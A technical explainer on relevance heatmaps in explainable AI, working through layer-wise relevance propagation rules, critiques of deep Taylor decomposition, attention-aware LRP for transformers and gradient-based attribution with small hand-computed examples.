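# Relevance heatmaps and inputs that people cannot read

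## What a relevance heatmap shows and which inputs people can read

A relevance heatmap is a coloured picture of how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The input may be a photograph, a sound recording, a sentence or a row of sensor readings. The output is usually a score for one class, such as "horse". Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make such models understandable to people, draw heatmaps to check what a trained model relies on and to find faults in it. Sometimes they also hope to learn something about the data.

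How much a person learns from a heatmap depends heavily on the kind of input it colours. If a photograph shows a horse with a copyright watermark in one corner, and the strong colours sit on the watermark while the horse stays pale, anyone can see that something has gone wrong. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) gives this as an example of an explanation that people understand immediately. Heatmaps of sound are harder to read. *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (Becker, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) represents a one-second recording of a man saying "zero" as 8,000 numbers, or samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. It colours them by their importance to a network that had to tell male speakers from female ones. Enlarged, the heatmap is a wavy line, red where a sample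 counted towards "male" and blue where it counted towards "female". The colouring is as fine-grained as on the horse, but hardly anyone could tell from a red stretch near the top of a wave what in the voice led to the network's decision.

### How an output becomes a coloured picture

Most of the models in question are neural networks, which calculate using small units, or neurons, arranged in layers. The bottom layer holds the input, and the top layer holds one score per class. Each unit above the bottom layer multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight set during training, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the result up. Many networks apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU) before passing the result up, which replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

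Anyone can follow a single unit with pencil and paper, but a network has so many units that following them all is difficult. VGG-16, a popular image classifier, has 16 layers and 138 million weights, and it performs 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one image of 224 by 224 pixels, according to Samek, Arras and colleagues in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

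An attribution method boils this calculation down to one number for each part of the input. That number is the part's relevance, and the heatmap is simply the full set of relevance scores drawn as colours over the input. For a very small model one can work the scores out by hand. Suppose the model computes

f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂

and the input is x₁ = 3, x₂ = 4. The output is 2. The first part of the input contributed 2 × 3 = 6 and the second contributed −1 × 4 = −4, and the two contributions add up to the output. Weight times value is how Samek and colleagues define relevance for linear models of this kind, and *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies attribution to recordings of how people walk, starts from the same product. Everything difficult about attribution comes from the fact that deep networks are not linear, so that no such list of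 products is there to be read off.

A positive relevance score marks part of the input as evidence for the class, a negative score marks it as evidence against the class, and a score near zero means that the part hardly counted. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which covers microscope images of tissue, scales the scores to between −1 and 1 and shows positive scores in red and negative scores in blue.

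A score is also measured against a baseline, a reference input that stands for "nothing there" or for some other point of comparison. In the small model, the baseline was implicitly (0, 0). If it had been (3, 0), the first part would have contributed nothing, because it equals its reference value, and the second would still have contributed −4. Changing the baseline can therefore change the explanation even when the input and the model stay the same. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) show this effect on handwritten digits in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Measured against a blank tile, the horizontal bar at the top of a 7 was the strongest evidence for "7". For a 2, they used the most similar 6 as the baseline, and the scores then highlighted the strokes that distinguish a 2 from a 6. A blank tile is an obvious baseline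 for digits, and silence may do for sound, but it is much less clear what "nothing there" would look like for a brain recording or a row of laboratory values.

An input has a separate heatmap for each of the model's outputs. The same authors scored a handwritten 4 with an open top once for the class "4" and once for the class "9". Because a 9 would have a stroke across the top, the empty patch there counted against "9" and strongly for "4". So a blank region can be relevant, and a pixel's relevance depends on which output is being explained.

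### Methods made for photographs

The best-known early heatmaps for deep networks came from image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a network they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They wanted to find the pixels where the smallest change would most affect the class score. To do this, they computed the gradient of the score, which contains one derivative per input number and requires a single backward pass through the network. For each pixel they kept the largest absolute derivative among its colour channels, and called the resulting picture a saliency map. They credit Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar technique for a different kind of classifier. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), used a more direct method, covering parts of a photograph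 and recording how the classifier's output changed.

With photographs, researchers can roughly check a heatmap against where people see the object. Simonyan and colleagues expected the salient pixels to fall on the object, and they used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a public contest. The boxes were wrong in 46.4 per cent of cases, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner. That is a respectable result, because the winner had trained on object locations and their network had seen only class labels. The check is imperfect, since a classifier may legitimately use the surroundings. It also depends on people being able to point to the object, and they cannot point to the part of a waveform that shows a speaker is male.

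Bach and colleagues wanted to know what had produced the score, whereas the gradient describes how the score would change if the input changed. In the small model, the gradient is (2, −1) for every input, so x₁ gets the same importance even when it is zero and contributes nothing. Their alternative, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among the units that produced it, until the whole score has been distributed over the input. Unlike a comparison with a blank tile, LRP does not need a second input.

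They tried it on photographs, synthetic shapes and handwritten digits, all of them images. They chose the digits partly because, with only ten classes, people can easily interpret the evidence for and against each one. They expected a human expert to check a decision intuitively by looking at the heatmap. That expectation is reasonable for pictures, and it is easy to overlook how much the method depends on it.

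LRP works on any numerical input to a layered network, so it handles a voltage exactly as it handles a pixel. Bach and colleagues hoped it would be used beyond image analysis, and others soon applied it, along with its heatmap display, to text, walking patterns, brain recordings and sound. More than a decade later, *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) still describes explanations of audio models as consisting largely of waveform relevance, heatmaps over spectrograms (pictures of which frequencies sound at which moment) and lists of feature scores.

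### Inputs whose parts mean nothing

An input is non-semantic when its individually scored parts mean nothing to the person reading the explanation. Taken strictly, this covers nearly everything that people feed to a neural network, including photographs, whose scored parts are pixels. Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, remark that if the colour of one particular pixel correlated with the answer "dog", this would be hard to make sense of and would quite likely be an accident of the data. People can read a heatmap of a photograph because neighbouring pixels form things they recognise. The reader sees a few thousand red pixels as a patch and recognises that the patch lies on an ear. The meaning comes entirely from this recognition, and Samek and colleagues list as a limitation of present methods that the recipient has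 to do this step unaided and can get it wrong.

With a waveform the gathering leads nowhere. Four hundred neighbouring samples make up a twentieth of a second, and what the eye sees in them is a wiggle. Many inputs are like this for most readers:

- brain recordings, where a part is the voltage at one electrode at one instant;
- spectra, where a part is the intensity at one wavelength;
- table columns after a mathematical transformation, where a new column may mix age, income and blood pressure in fixed proportions and has no name of its own;
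- embedding coordinates, the numbers by which a network represents a word or another item internally.

Longo and colleagues describe an "interpretation gap" between the scores and their meaning, which they consider much larger for a set of parallel time series or a complex biological sequence than for the horse.

*What is relevant in a text document?* applies LRP to document classifiers, and people can easily read the words in a document. A network that processes language, however, does not take in the words themselves. In one model that Samek and colleagues examine, each word enters as 32 embedding coordinates, and people could not make sense of a heatmap over those. They add up the 32 scores and colour the word with the total. This works because it is known which coordinates belong to which word. A waveform does not come divided into meaningful pieces, so somebody has to decide where each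 piece begins and ends.

Heatmaps can also mislead when people can read the input easily. In a clear photograph of a cat, the heatmap may colour the ear when the model has used something in that patch that no person would notice. Blandfort and colleagues cite research on adversarial noise, slight disturbances of an image that cause a network to make errors, as evidence that convolutional networks (the usual type for images) are typically sensitive to things to which humans are not, even though people labelled the training images. Strictly speaking, such an input is semantic, but its heatmap may be more misleading than a coloured waveform, because people know that they do not understand the waveform but may wrongly assume that the model recognised the ear.

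Whether an input can be read depends on the reader as well as the data. Blandfort and colleagues define information as interpretable by somebody if that person has a way of getting from it to a meaning. Their definition allows only yes or no, while in practice there are degrees, but it seems right to define interpretability relative to a person. A cardiologist looking at a heart trace sees the waves of a single beat, each with a name and a normal shape. The individual samples mean nothing, but together they form something familiar, as the pixels of a photograph do. The patient sees only a jagged line, as most people do when they look at the sound wave. Similarly, pathologists can read tissue images that other people cannot. Readability also depends on which sense is used, since the 8,000 numbers that people cannot read by eye become a word that a small child understands when played through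 a loudspeaker. Calling an input non-semantic is therefore incomplete without specifying for whom and in what form of display.

### Three questions about any heatmap

Between the model and a person who is better off for having seen the heatmap, three things have to go right.

Researchers call a heatmap *faithful* if its scores reflect the model. Samek and colleagues wrote that an explanation is useless unless it picks out the features the model used. A heatmap can look convincing without being faithful, though people may be tempted to judge heatmaps of photographs by eye. Bach and colleagues conceded that it was unclear how else to assess a heatmap, although they proposed a first numerical test. When people cannot read the input, they cannot judge the heatmap by eye and have to rely almost entirely on numerical tests.

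Even if the coloured waveform is perfectly faithful to the model, a reader may learn nothing from it. Researchers can test faithfulness without human participants, but whether people understand what the scores mean depends on the reader, so only a study with readers can settle it.

A heatmap is actionable if it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, with a benefit that can be checked. For example, an engineer might remove watermarks from the training photographs, or a doctor might overrule a wrong diagnosis. Understanding the heatmap is not always enough, because a reader may know exactly what the model relied on and have no way to change it. Understanding is not always necessary either. An engineer could delete a stretch of signal with suspiciously high scores, retrain the model and measure the improvement without finding out what the stretch contained.

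## How layer-wise relevance propagation computes its scores

LRP needs two passes through the network for every heatmap. The forward pass is the ordinary calculation from input to output, during which the software stores the value of every unit. The backward pass uses these values to divide the output score, layer by layer, down to the input. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is large enough to show all of it:

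h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂)

y = h₁ + 2h₂

For the input x = (1, 2), h₁ is 1 + 2 = 3 and h₂ is 2 − 1 = 1, so the output is y = 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. LRP has to divide this 5 between x₁ and x₂.

### From the output back to the input

The user first chooses which output to explain. In a classifier, this is normally the score of the predicted class. Samek and colleagues use the score before the softmax, the last step of many classifiers, which turns scores into probabilities. If the network misclassified the input, they suggest starting from the correct class instead, to see which parts of the input supported that class. The small network has only one output, so that output starts with a relevance of 5.

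Write zᵢⱼ for the contribution of unit i to unit j in the layer above, which is the value of unit i times the weight between them. The basic rule is then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The fraction is unit i's share of everything that went into unit j. The outer sum adds up what unit i receives from all the units that it feeds. In the example the steps are:

- The output received 3 from h₁ and 2 from h₂. So h₁ gets 3/5 × 5 = 3 and h₂ gets 2/5 × 5 = 2.
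- h₁ received 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂. It passes 1/3 × 3 = 1 to x₁ and 2/3 × 3 = 2 to x₂.
- h₂ received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which add up to 1. It passes 2/1 × 2 = 4 to x₁ and −1/1 × 2 = −2 to x₂.

In total, x₁ receives 1 + 4 = 5 and x₂ receives 2 − 2 = 0, so a heatmap would show x₁ in deep red and x₂ without colour. The zero correctly describes the net effect of x₂, but it doesn't mean that the network ignored x₂, which adds 2 to the output through h₁ and subtracts 2 through h₂. Because these effects cancel, replacing x₂ with zero leaves y at 5.

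Scores can also cancel when they are turned into colours. A colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, and LRP scores each value. In *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) add the three scores and colour the pixel by the sum, with green for neutral, yellow to dark red for positive and blue for negative. A pixel with +3 in one channel and −3 in another looks the same as a pixel that played no part. When Samek and colleagues lay a heatmap over the photograph, they take the absolute value of each sum and blur the result slightly. This makes the picture easier to look at, but it gives evidence for and against the class the same colour.

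### Conservation, and where relevance leaks out

The basic rule neither creates nor destroys relevance, because the shares that each unit hands down add up to one:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ (Σᵢ zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) = Σⱼ Rⱼ

Conservation holds between any two neighbouring layers, and therefore from the output to the input. It puts the scores in the same units as the output, so a relevance of 2 means 2 of the output's 5 points. But it is a weak guarantee, because the pairs (5, 0), (0, 5) and (105, −100) all add up to 5, and conservation alone gives no reason to prefer one of them.

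In practice, the relevance scores of the inputs rarely add up exactly to the output, and biases are one reason. Suppose h₁ had a bias of 1, so that h₁ = ReLU(1 + 2 + 1) = 4 and y = 6. The relevance of h₁ would be 4, with 1 going to x₁, 2 to x₂ and 1 to the bias. The inputs would then add up to 5, one short of the output. Samek and colleagues treat the bias as an extra unit whose value is always one, so the total including this unit still equals the output. But the unit is not part of the input, so its relevance does not appear on the heatmap.

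### Why there are several rules

The basic rule divides by a sum that may be close to zero. If a unit receives 2 and −1.99, the sum is 0.01, and the unit passes down 200 times its relevance to one input and −199 times to the other. h₂ is a milder case, with a relevance of 2 that it passed down as 4 and −2. Over many layers, such swings build up into noise.

Gradients offer another way to see the same problem. In ReLU networks, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. In the example, y simplifies to 5x₁ as long as both hidden units are active, so the gradient is (5, 0) and gradient times input is again (5, 0). The gradient of a very deep network can change wildly between two almost identical inputs, which researchers call gradient shattering, and the basic rule's scores can change wildly with it.

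The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε · sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 1 at both layers, the output divides by 6 instead of 5, so h₁ gets 3/6 × 5 = 2.5 and h₂ gets 2/6 × 5 ≈ 1.67. h₁ divides by 4 and passes 0.625 to x₁ and 1.25 to x₂. h₂ divides by 2 and passes 1.67 to x₁ and −0.83 to x₂. The scores are about 2.29 for x₁ and 0.42 for x₂, which add up to 2.71. The other 2.29 is lost because ε, which keeps the division stable, makes each divisor larger. h₂, whose value is only 1, loses half its relevance and h₁ only a quarter, because ε is meant to shrink weak or contradictory contributions. As a side effect, x₂ now has a positive score, because its negative influence ran through the weaker unit.

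An ε of 1 is very large for such a small network. Samek and colleagues use 0.001 for a network that reads questions, and with that value the example's scores would be almost the same as under the basic rule. In their 2016 paper, Bach and colleagues use 100 for an older kind of image classifier, and at one step they chose that value by looking at the pictures.

The gamma rule strengthens positive weights before dividing. Write aᵢ for the value of unit i and wᵢⱼ⁺ for the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise:

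Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺)] Rⱼ

Setting γ = 1 doubles every positive weight. This changes nothing at the output or at h₁, where all the weights are positive and keep their proportions. At h₂ the contributions become 4 and −1, which sum to 3, so x₁ receives 4/3 × 2 ≈ 2.67 and x₂ receives −1/3 × 2 ≈ −0.67. The totals are 3.67 and 1.33. Samek and colleagues recommend the rule for convolutional layers because, in a deep stack of them, it is hard to tell whether a single pixel raised or lowered the score, and it is more practical to spread the relevance over a group of pixels.

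The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 drops the negative contributions. The output again passes 3 to h₁ and 2 to h₂, and h₁ again passes 1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. But h₂ now passes its whole relevance of 2 to x₁, the only input that raised it, so the result is (3, 2). Neither denominator can come close to zero through cancellation. No score can be negative, so this version cannot show evidence against a class. With α = 2 and β = 1, h₂ would pass on 4 through its positive contributions and −2 through its negative ones. But h₁ has no negative contributions, so the formula would make it pass on 6 instead of 3. This setting therefore conserves relevance only at units that receive both positive and negative contributions.

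| Rule | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.29 | 0.42 | 2.71 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The network, the input and the output are the same in every row. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that x₂ contributed nothing to the output, while someone who saw only the last would conclude that it contributed two fifths. If x₁ and x₂ were patches of a photograph, a viewer might notice that one of the heatmaps looked strange, but if they were two unnamed columns of a table, nothing in the heatmaps would look suspicious.

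### Different rules at different depths

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, show what goes wrong with a photograph of a dog and a cat. Using the basic rule throughout, they got a noisy picture. Alpha-beta throughout gave a clean one, but the picture for "Bernese mountain dog" and the picture for "tiger cat" highlighted the same places. (For some rules there is even a proof that the scores hardly depend on the network's later layers.)

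Practitioners therefore began to combine rules. They use the epsilon rule with a small constant for the fully connected layers near the output, where the network separates the classes, and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below. At the input they often use the flat rule, which divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs, or a rule that accounts for the range of possible pixel values.

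Combining rules had become common because the heatmaps looked better, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested whether they were better. To check that the networks used the objects in the photographs, they first covered either the object or the background, and found that covering the object lowered the score more. They then computed what fraction of the positive relevance fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object, on 50,000 photographs from one collection and about 10,000 from another. The combination of rules located objects and separated classes better than single rules did. Brain recordings have no such boxes, so the rules have to be chosen on some other basis.

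For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer, since this leaves nothing to tune. If an objective test of the explanations exists, they recommend trying many combinations and keeping the best. As exceptions, they report that epsilon worked well on a network for classifying text, and that α = 1, β = 0 worked very well on a network that answers questions about pictures, although it is not selective enough on typical image classifiers.

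The flat rule also controls how coarse a heatmap is. Bach and colleagues stopped the normal calculation some layers above the input and spread each unit's relevance evenly over the image region it covers. The fine heatmaps showed which small cues the classifier had picked up, such as hard edges, and the coarse ones showed which part of the scene it relied on. Bach and colleagues point out that in a fully connected layer, where every unit receives every input, the flat rule would produce a uniform and meaningless heatmap. In the small network, it gives (2.5, 2.5) for any input with an output of 5.

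### The Taylor-expansion argument

So far the rules are recipes. Montavon, Bach and colleagues proposed a justification for them in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point x̃ by its value at that point plus, for each input, the slope times the distance moved:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

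If the reference point is a root point, meaning the function is zero there, the terms of the sum divide the whole output among the inputs. This works badly when applied to a deep network in one step, because the gradients are noisy and few of the many possible root points are both close to the input and similar to real data. Deep Taylor decomposition instead does a separate small expansion at every unit, where the function is simple.

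The relevance of a unit must be a simple function too, and the theory assumes that it equals the unit's value times a constant. For h₂ in the example the constant is 2, so its relevance is 2 × (2x₁ − 0.5x₂) as long as the unit is active. The slopes are 4 and −1. A root point is any point where 2x₁ = 0.5x₂, and there are many:

- From (0, 0), the distances are 1 and 2, and h₂ passes on 4 and −2. This is the basic rule.
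- From (0.5, 2), only x₁ has moved, by 0.5, and h₂ passes on 2 and 0. This is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0.
- From (1, 4), only x₂ has moved, by −2, and h₂ passes on 0 and 2.

Adding the 1 and 2 from h₁ gives final scores of (5, 0), (3, 2) and (1, 4). The last pair makes x₂ four times as important as x₁. It comes from a valid expansion of h₂ and conserves relevance.

Defenders of the theory answer that the root point should be close to the actual input and should be one that the layer could really receive. The point (0.5, 2) is half a unit away from the input, while the other two are at least 2 away. Samek and colleagues argue that the basic rule is noisy because its root point lies at the origin, far from the data, and that the epsilon and gamma rules do better because their root points are closer. On this view, the theory explains the known rules and helps to design new ones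 for particular kinds of layer.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, reject the justification. A ReLU network's output is a linear function of its input as long as the same units stay active, but the slopes change when a unit switches on or off. A first-order expansion is therefore valid only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. These regions can be tiny in deep networks, and Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the area from which the root point can be chosen.

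They then distinguish two cases. If the root points stay fixed while the input moves slightly, the scores of the entire procedure reduce to the gradient times the distance from the root point, which is the noisy quantity the method was meant to improve on. If the root points move with the input, their movement enters the formula for the next layer down. The theory does not limit this movement, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any set of scores.

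In a test on a three-layer network with random weights and 1,000 random inputs, none of the four usual rules tested always put its root points on the same linear piece as the input. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.7 per cent of the root points passed, even though the test was lenient and only required the network to have equal slopes at the root point and the input. In 13.85 per cent of cases, the network gave the same output at both points, so the difference between them could not explain the output.

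An untrained toy network is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, but Sixt and Landgraf needed only a counterexample, because reviews had cited the theory as a reason to trust LRP. Samek and colleagues argue that the constant in a unit's relevance hardly varies, because it comes from several nested sums over many units. Sixt and Landgraf reply that this can hold only within one flat piece, and that the root points are not guaranteed to stay inside it. It seems fair to keep the rules as recipes, some of which work well, but to stop treating the mathematics as a justification for them.

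Sixt and Landgraf also quote a 2019 overview by Montavon and colleagues, which advises inspecting the layers of the network and asking the user which kind of explanation is easiest to understand. A user who cannot read the input has no good way to answer that question.

### What attention and normalisation require

Most language models are transformers, and their layers do more than multiply by fixed weights and add. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a row of embedding coordinates. In its attention layers it computes three further rows of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, turns the results into attention weights with a softmax, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. With Q, K and V for the tables of queries, keys and values, and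 d for the length of a key, this is

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), O = AV

Here both factors of a product depend on the input, so it is unclear which of them should get the relevance. This problem was already known from LSTMs, an older type of network for text, in which one unit acts as a gate and multiplies the signal from another. Samek and colleagues compare giving all the relevance to the signal, splitting it equally between gate and signal, and splitting it in proportion to their values. Giving it all to the signal clearly worked best on standard LSTMs.

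Early work on transformers avoided part of the difficulty. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP only to identify the most important attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, and did not trace relevance back to the tokens. CP-LRP, the method of Ali and colleagues (2022), treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values, much like the signal rule for LSTMs. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of CP-LRP had no rule for the layers between the attention layers.

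Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted relevance to reach every part of the model, and worked out a rule for each operation:

- In a product of two numbers, each gets half the relevance. For O = AV this means half for the attention weights and half for the values.
- For the softmax, Rᵢ = xᵢ(Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′), where xᵢ is a score going in, sᵢ the weight coming out and R′ the relevance arriving from above. If every xᵢ is zero, the softmax still gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N. This default owes nothing to the input, so the rule lets the relevance disappear into a hidden bias.
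- A normalisation layer divides a row of numbers by a measure of its size, to keep the values in a steady range. The rule treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged.

The last rule prevents relevance from being lost in normalisation. Doubling the whole row barely changes the normalised result, so the slope in that direction is almost zero, and an expansion around the actual input loses about 99 per cent of the relevance to the bias. Achtibat and colleagues therefore expand around zero and leave out the bias. For the softmax, they expand around the actual input and keep the bias. Each choice has a sensible reason, but the reasons come from outside the Taylor theory, and Sixt and Landgraf complained about this freedom to choose.

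To test the scores, Achtibat and colleagues replaced the tokens of a text one after another, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output, where a larger area is better. On film reviews classified by the language model LLaMa 2, AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72 and gradient times input 0.12. On a transformer for images, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule in the ordinary layers and 6.06 with the gamma rule, while AttnLRP, also with gamma, scored 6.19. Almost all of the improvement on images therefore came from switching between two old rules rather than from the new treatment of attention.

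You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, object to dividing products in half. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program first multiplies 2 by 3, the 4 gets half of the relevance, and the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, yet its most important input has changed because of where a programmer put the brackets. (Dividing all three factors in one step would give 8 each.)

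They use leave-one-out as the standard, which sets one input to zero and records how far the output falls. In the product, this gives every factor a score of 24, whatever the order. Leave-one-out is itself imperfect, since the three scores add up to 72 for an output of 24. On two collections of reviews, they found that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did, mainly because CP-LRP skips the softmax in the middle and later layers. AttnLRP still does better in tests that insert or delete many tokens. Which method is more faithful therefore depends on whether the test removes one token or many.

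*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different gap, which is that earlier versions of LRP gave no relevance to a token's position. A transformer has no built-in way to track the order of tokens, so it needs extra numbers that encode each token's position. In some models these numbers are added to the embedding, and Bakish and colleagues divide the relevance between the two in proportion to their values. For example, if a coordinate is the sum of 3 from the word and 1 from its position, and has a relevance of 4, the word gets 3 and the position gets 1. Many newer models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, and for these they collect the position's relevance in every layer. In their tests the method did better than AttnLRP on both text and images. However, they add up only the positive parts for a token's final score, so these scores no longer sum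 to the output.

Other recent work makes LRP easier to run. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) drops the hand-written rules for each type of layer and instead follows the record of elementary operations that the software keeps during the forward pass. This saves a lot of work on new kinds of model, but it presumably does not remove the problem with the brackets, because the record includes the order of the multiplications. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes AttnLRP as the input times a modified gradient, computed in a single backward pass, and applies it to a forecasting transformer. It then averages the absolute scores over many examples to rank the inputs.

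### What the score of a token refers to

A language model generates text one token at a time, and at each step it computes a score for every possible next token. A heatmap over a prompt explains one score at one step. When Achtibat and colleagues gave a small model the beginning of a sentence about where ice bears live, it continued with "Arctic", and they computed relevance for that word. The next word would have a different heatmap. To make a single heatmap for a whole answer, somebody has to decide how to combine the steps.

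When the scores of a token's embedding coordinates are added up, positive and negative parts can cancel, as they do for x₂ in the small network. Under the basic, epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules, a coordinate whose value is zero also always gets a score of zero, because it contributes zero to every unit above. Zero may mean black for a pixel, but it has no particular meaning for an embedding coordinate, and it is the normal reading in sensor data that engineers have shifted to an average of zero. A sensor at that reading would get no colour in the heatmap, even if the model used the reading as evidence that nothing was wrong.

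The methods give a token relevance for different things. Under CP-LRP, a token receives relevance in an attention layer only for the content it supplies through its value. Under AttnLRP, half of the relevance goes to the attention weights, and whatever the softmax does not absorb continues to the queries and keys, so a token also receives relevance for directing attention to other tokens. The word "not" could then score highly because of its own content or because it directed attention to the next word, and the heatmap would show the same colour either way. With the method of Bakish and colleagues, part of the score may come from the token's position in the sentence.

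## How gradient, occlusion and Shapley scores differ

The small network used to illustrate LRP also suits the other common attribution methods, because anyone can work out their scores by hand. In one line it is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 2 ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂)

Its output is 5 at (1, 2), 0 at (0, 0), 5 at (1, 0) and 2 at (0, 2). These four values are enough to check most of the table.

| Method | Question it answers | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
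|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change with this input? | 5 | 0 | – |
| Gradient times input | What does this input contribute at the current slopes? | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | What does it contribute if all inputs grow together from zero? | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients from (1, 0) | The same, starting from (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion to zero | How far does the output fall if only this input is missing? | 3 | 0 | 3 |
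| Shapley values, zero baseline | What does it add on average if inputs arrive in random order? | 4 | 1 | 5 |

All six rows are correct. They differ because the methods answer different questions about the same function.

### Slopes and contributions

The gradient score of an input is the derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ, which gives (5, 0) at (1, 2). *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a model of savings, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, to show how gradients differ from contributions. A new dollar adds more to the final capital C if it is invested in x₂, which has the larger gradient. But if $100,000 is already invested in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂, then x₁ contributes $105,000 to the final capital and x₂ only $10,000.

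For a linear model, gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ, gives these contributions exactly. In other models it can fail badly, because it uses only the slope at the input itself. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. The output then stays flat, which researchers call saturation. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both gradient methods give x a score of zero, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

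The proof that LRP's basic rule matches gradient times input in ReLU networks is short if there are no biases. It follows the relevance downwards. Write aⱼ for the value of a unit and zⱼ for its sum before the ReLU, and suppose the relevance of every unit in some layer is Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ. This holds at the output, where the derivative is 1. The basic rule then gives a unit in the layer below

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (aⱼ / zⱼ) ∂y/∂aⱼ

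The ratio aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. These values equal the ReLU's slopes, so the sum is the chain rule for ∂y/∂aᵢ, and Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ. Repeating the step down to the input gives gradient times input.

The argument fails for other activation functions. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function used in older networks, has the value 0.5025 at z = 0.01, so the ratio of output to input is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP with the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful scores in such networks. If the rule counts the bias as part of zⱼ, as in Ancona and colleagues' version, the equality still holds, but the scores' total falls short of the output. If the rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, it distributes the bias's part among the inputs, and the scores no longer match the gradient.

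Because of this equality, the basic rule also has the saturation problem. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, it assigns no relevance to x and the entire output to the bias, although they credit LRP with avoiding the problem.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy for saturation is to average the slope over a whole journey. Integrated Gradients starts at a baseline x′, moves to the input in a straight line, and computes

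IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the saturated example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so x's score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct. In practice, the software takes between 20 and 300 steps along the line. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′).

On the small network, no hidden unit switches off along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), so the slopes stay at (5, 0) and the result equals gradient times input. If the line starts at (1, 0) instead, the output is already 5 there, so there is no change in output to divide between the inputs.

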